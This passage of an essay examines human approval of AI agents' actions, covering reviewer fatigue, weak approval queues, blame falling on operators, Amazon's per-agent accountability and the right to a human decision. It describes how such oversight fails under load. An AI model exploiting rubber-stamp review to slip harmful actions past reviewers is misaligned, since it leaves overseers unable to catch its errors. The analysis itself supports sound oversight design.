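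A company might decide that an agent is too error-prone to change customers' accounts unsupervised, so it adds an approval queue and launches the agent. It would not have launched the agent without the queue, but if the reviewers catch only a small share of the agent's errors, customers are nearly as exposed as they would be with no review.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to show that the algorithm is appropriate at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would also have a say before adoption. For an approval queue, the equivalent evidence would be a measurement of how many of the bad actions reviewers catch under a realistic load.

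A defender of oversight rules can answer that without them, companies would run the same flawed systems with no reviewer, and the people affected would lose a legal basis for complaint. The Uber case, which began with complaints from 171 French drivers, succeeded, subject to appeal, because the law requires a human role. Regulators can also raise the standard, as the ICO did when it refused to count the manager's glance at red candidates. This answer is persuasive where someone checks the quality of the review, but Green's objection still holds where the rule requires only a person in the process, as with the UK's intelligence services.

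### Who takes the blame

Approval also affects who is held responsible for a failure. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a person who had little control over it. Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

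One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators believed the valve was shut and cut back the emergency cooling. They received much of the blame, although the panel was misleading. A programmer who approves "run cleanup.sh" may be in a similar position when the script turns out to delete a shared server's files. The log includes the programmer's name, but not the names of the people who designed the prompt or decided how many requests one person should handle.

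However, operators with limited control still have some influence over the outcome. In the crash of Air France flight 447, another of Elish's cases, the autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and one of the pilots then kept raising the nose while the aircraft stalled. Confusing signals help explain the mistake, but the pilot's actions contributed to the crash. Operators would also have less reason to be careful if they were never held responsible.

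Blame should therefore depend on what each person could have changed. A programmer who ignored a clear warning on a quiet afternoon deserves more blame than one who had to decide 200 requests an hour. In the second case, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever set the workload. Investigators need the queue's volume and the text of each request, as well as the approver's name, to tell the two cases apart.

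### Approve each action, or answer for all of them?

Brandwine thinks companies should rely much less on approvals. He told Lyons (2026), in *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*, that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compares them with hospital staff who stop responding to alarms after too many false ones. He would keep human approval for cases that absolutely need it, and says it can't work at high speed.

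He proposes "accountability end to end" instead. Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the log records that an agent acted on Eric's behalf, not that Eric acted himself. Whoever deployed the agent is accountable for what it does, including an outage caused by a script it wrote. Amazon also bans some destructive actions, caps each agent's privileges and generates narrower permissions for each task. The Next Web reports that IBM takes a similar view and has called the human in the loop a form of "liability laundering", which is close to Elish's complaint.

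The evidence supports Brandwine's premise about approvals, except that Anthropic's testers did badly from the start instead of starting well and declining. There is less evidence for his remedy of giving each agent a named owner. A person who will answer for an agent has a reason to restrict it before it starts, when there is time to think. But Brandwine offers no figures showing that named owners prevent accidents, and blaming someone after an outage doesn't restore the database. The owner could also become a crumple zone, answering for other people's choices, if managers insist that staff use agents and a security team sets the permissions.

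Amazon's own practice appears mixed. In March 2026, three months before the interview, it began requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted code changes by junior and mid-level staff, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which drew on a *Financial Times* report. A senior engineer can spend more time on a code change than a permission prompt allows, so the rule may be consistent with Brandwine's advice. But if it covers every AI-assisted change, the volume could soon cause the decline he describes.

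Mitchell and colleagues accept that reviewers' performance declines but want companies to support the reviewers. They recommend rotating people, training them to notice their own fatigue, preserving their skills and adding deliberate pauses where a decision needs thought. They did not test these measures, and rotation takes staff time that a team with a busy queue may not have. Mitchell and colleagues also object that users bear almost all the burden of oversight, while developers and employers control the conditions that make it possible. Making one user answer for everything an agent does could add to that burden.

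Another objection to Brandwine is that someone who may lose a job, a benefit or an income is owed a decision by a person, regardless of how many errors people catch. The Dutch Data Protection Authority links human discretion to dignity, because a person can listen, interpret an unusual case and make an exception. It also concedes that people have biases an algorithm may lack and can struggle to weigh many factors at once.

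The two views conflict when the machine is more accurate. Suppose a model decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 2% wrong, while attentive officials would get 4% wrong, or 200 more claims. Someone who cares only about outcomes would choose the model and name a person to answer for it. Someone who thinks claimants are owed a human decision might accept the extra errors, though the 200 claimants affected could reasonably object.

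This second view doesn't support fast approvals. If a reviewer spends 1.2 seconds on a claimant's file, no person has considered the claim, even if the log records an approval. Anyone who believes in a right to a human decision should therefore insist on time and attention even more firmly than Brandwine does. The right also covers only part of what agents do, since nobody is owed a human decision about, for example, a programmer's temporary files.

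Where the right does apply, naming an owner for the agent would not satisfy it. Under the ICO's draft, designing a system doesn't count as involvement in its later decisions, and by the same reasoning, being accountable for those decisions afterwards wouldn't count either. If a UK company let an agent reject applicants under a named owner, it would still be making solely automated decisions and would owe each applicant the legal safeguards.

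Those safeguards are a compromise in which the machine decides and a person reconsiders if asked. This concentrates human attention on the cases people care about, but it puts the work on those affected, who may not know they can object or may lack the energy to. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal a PXDX denial.
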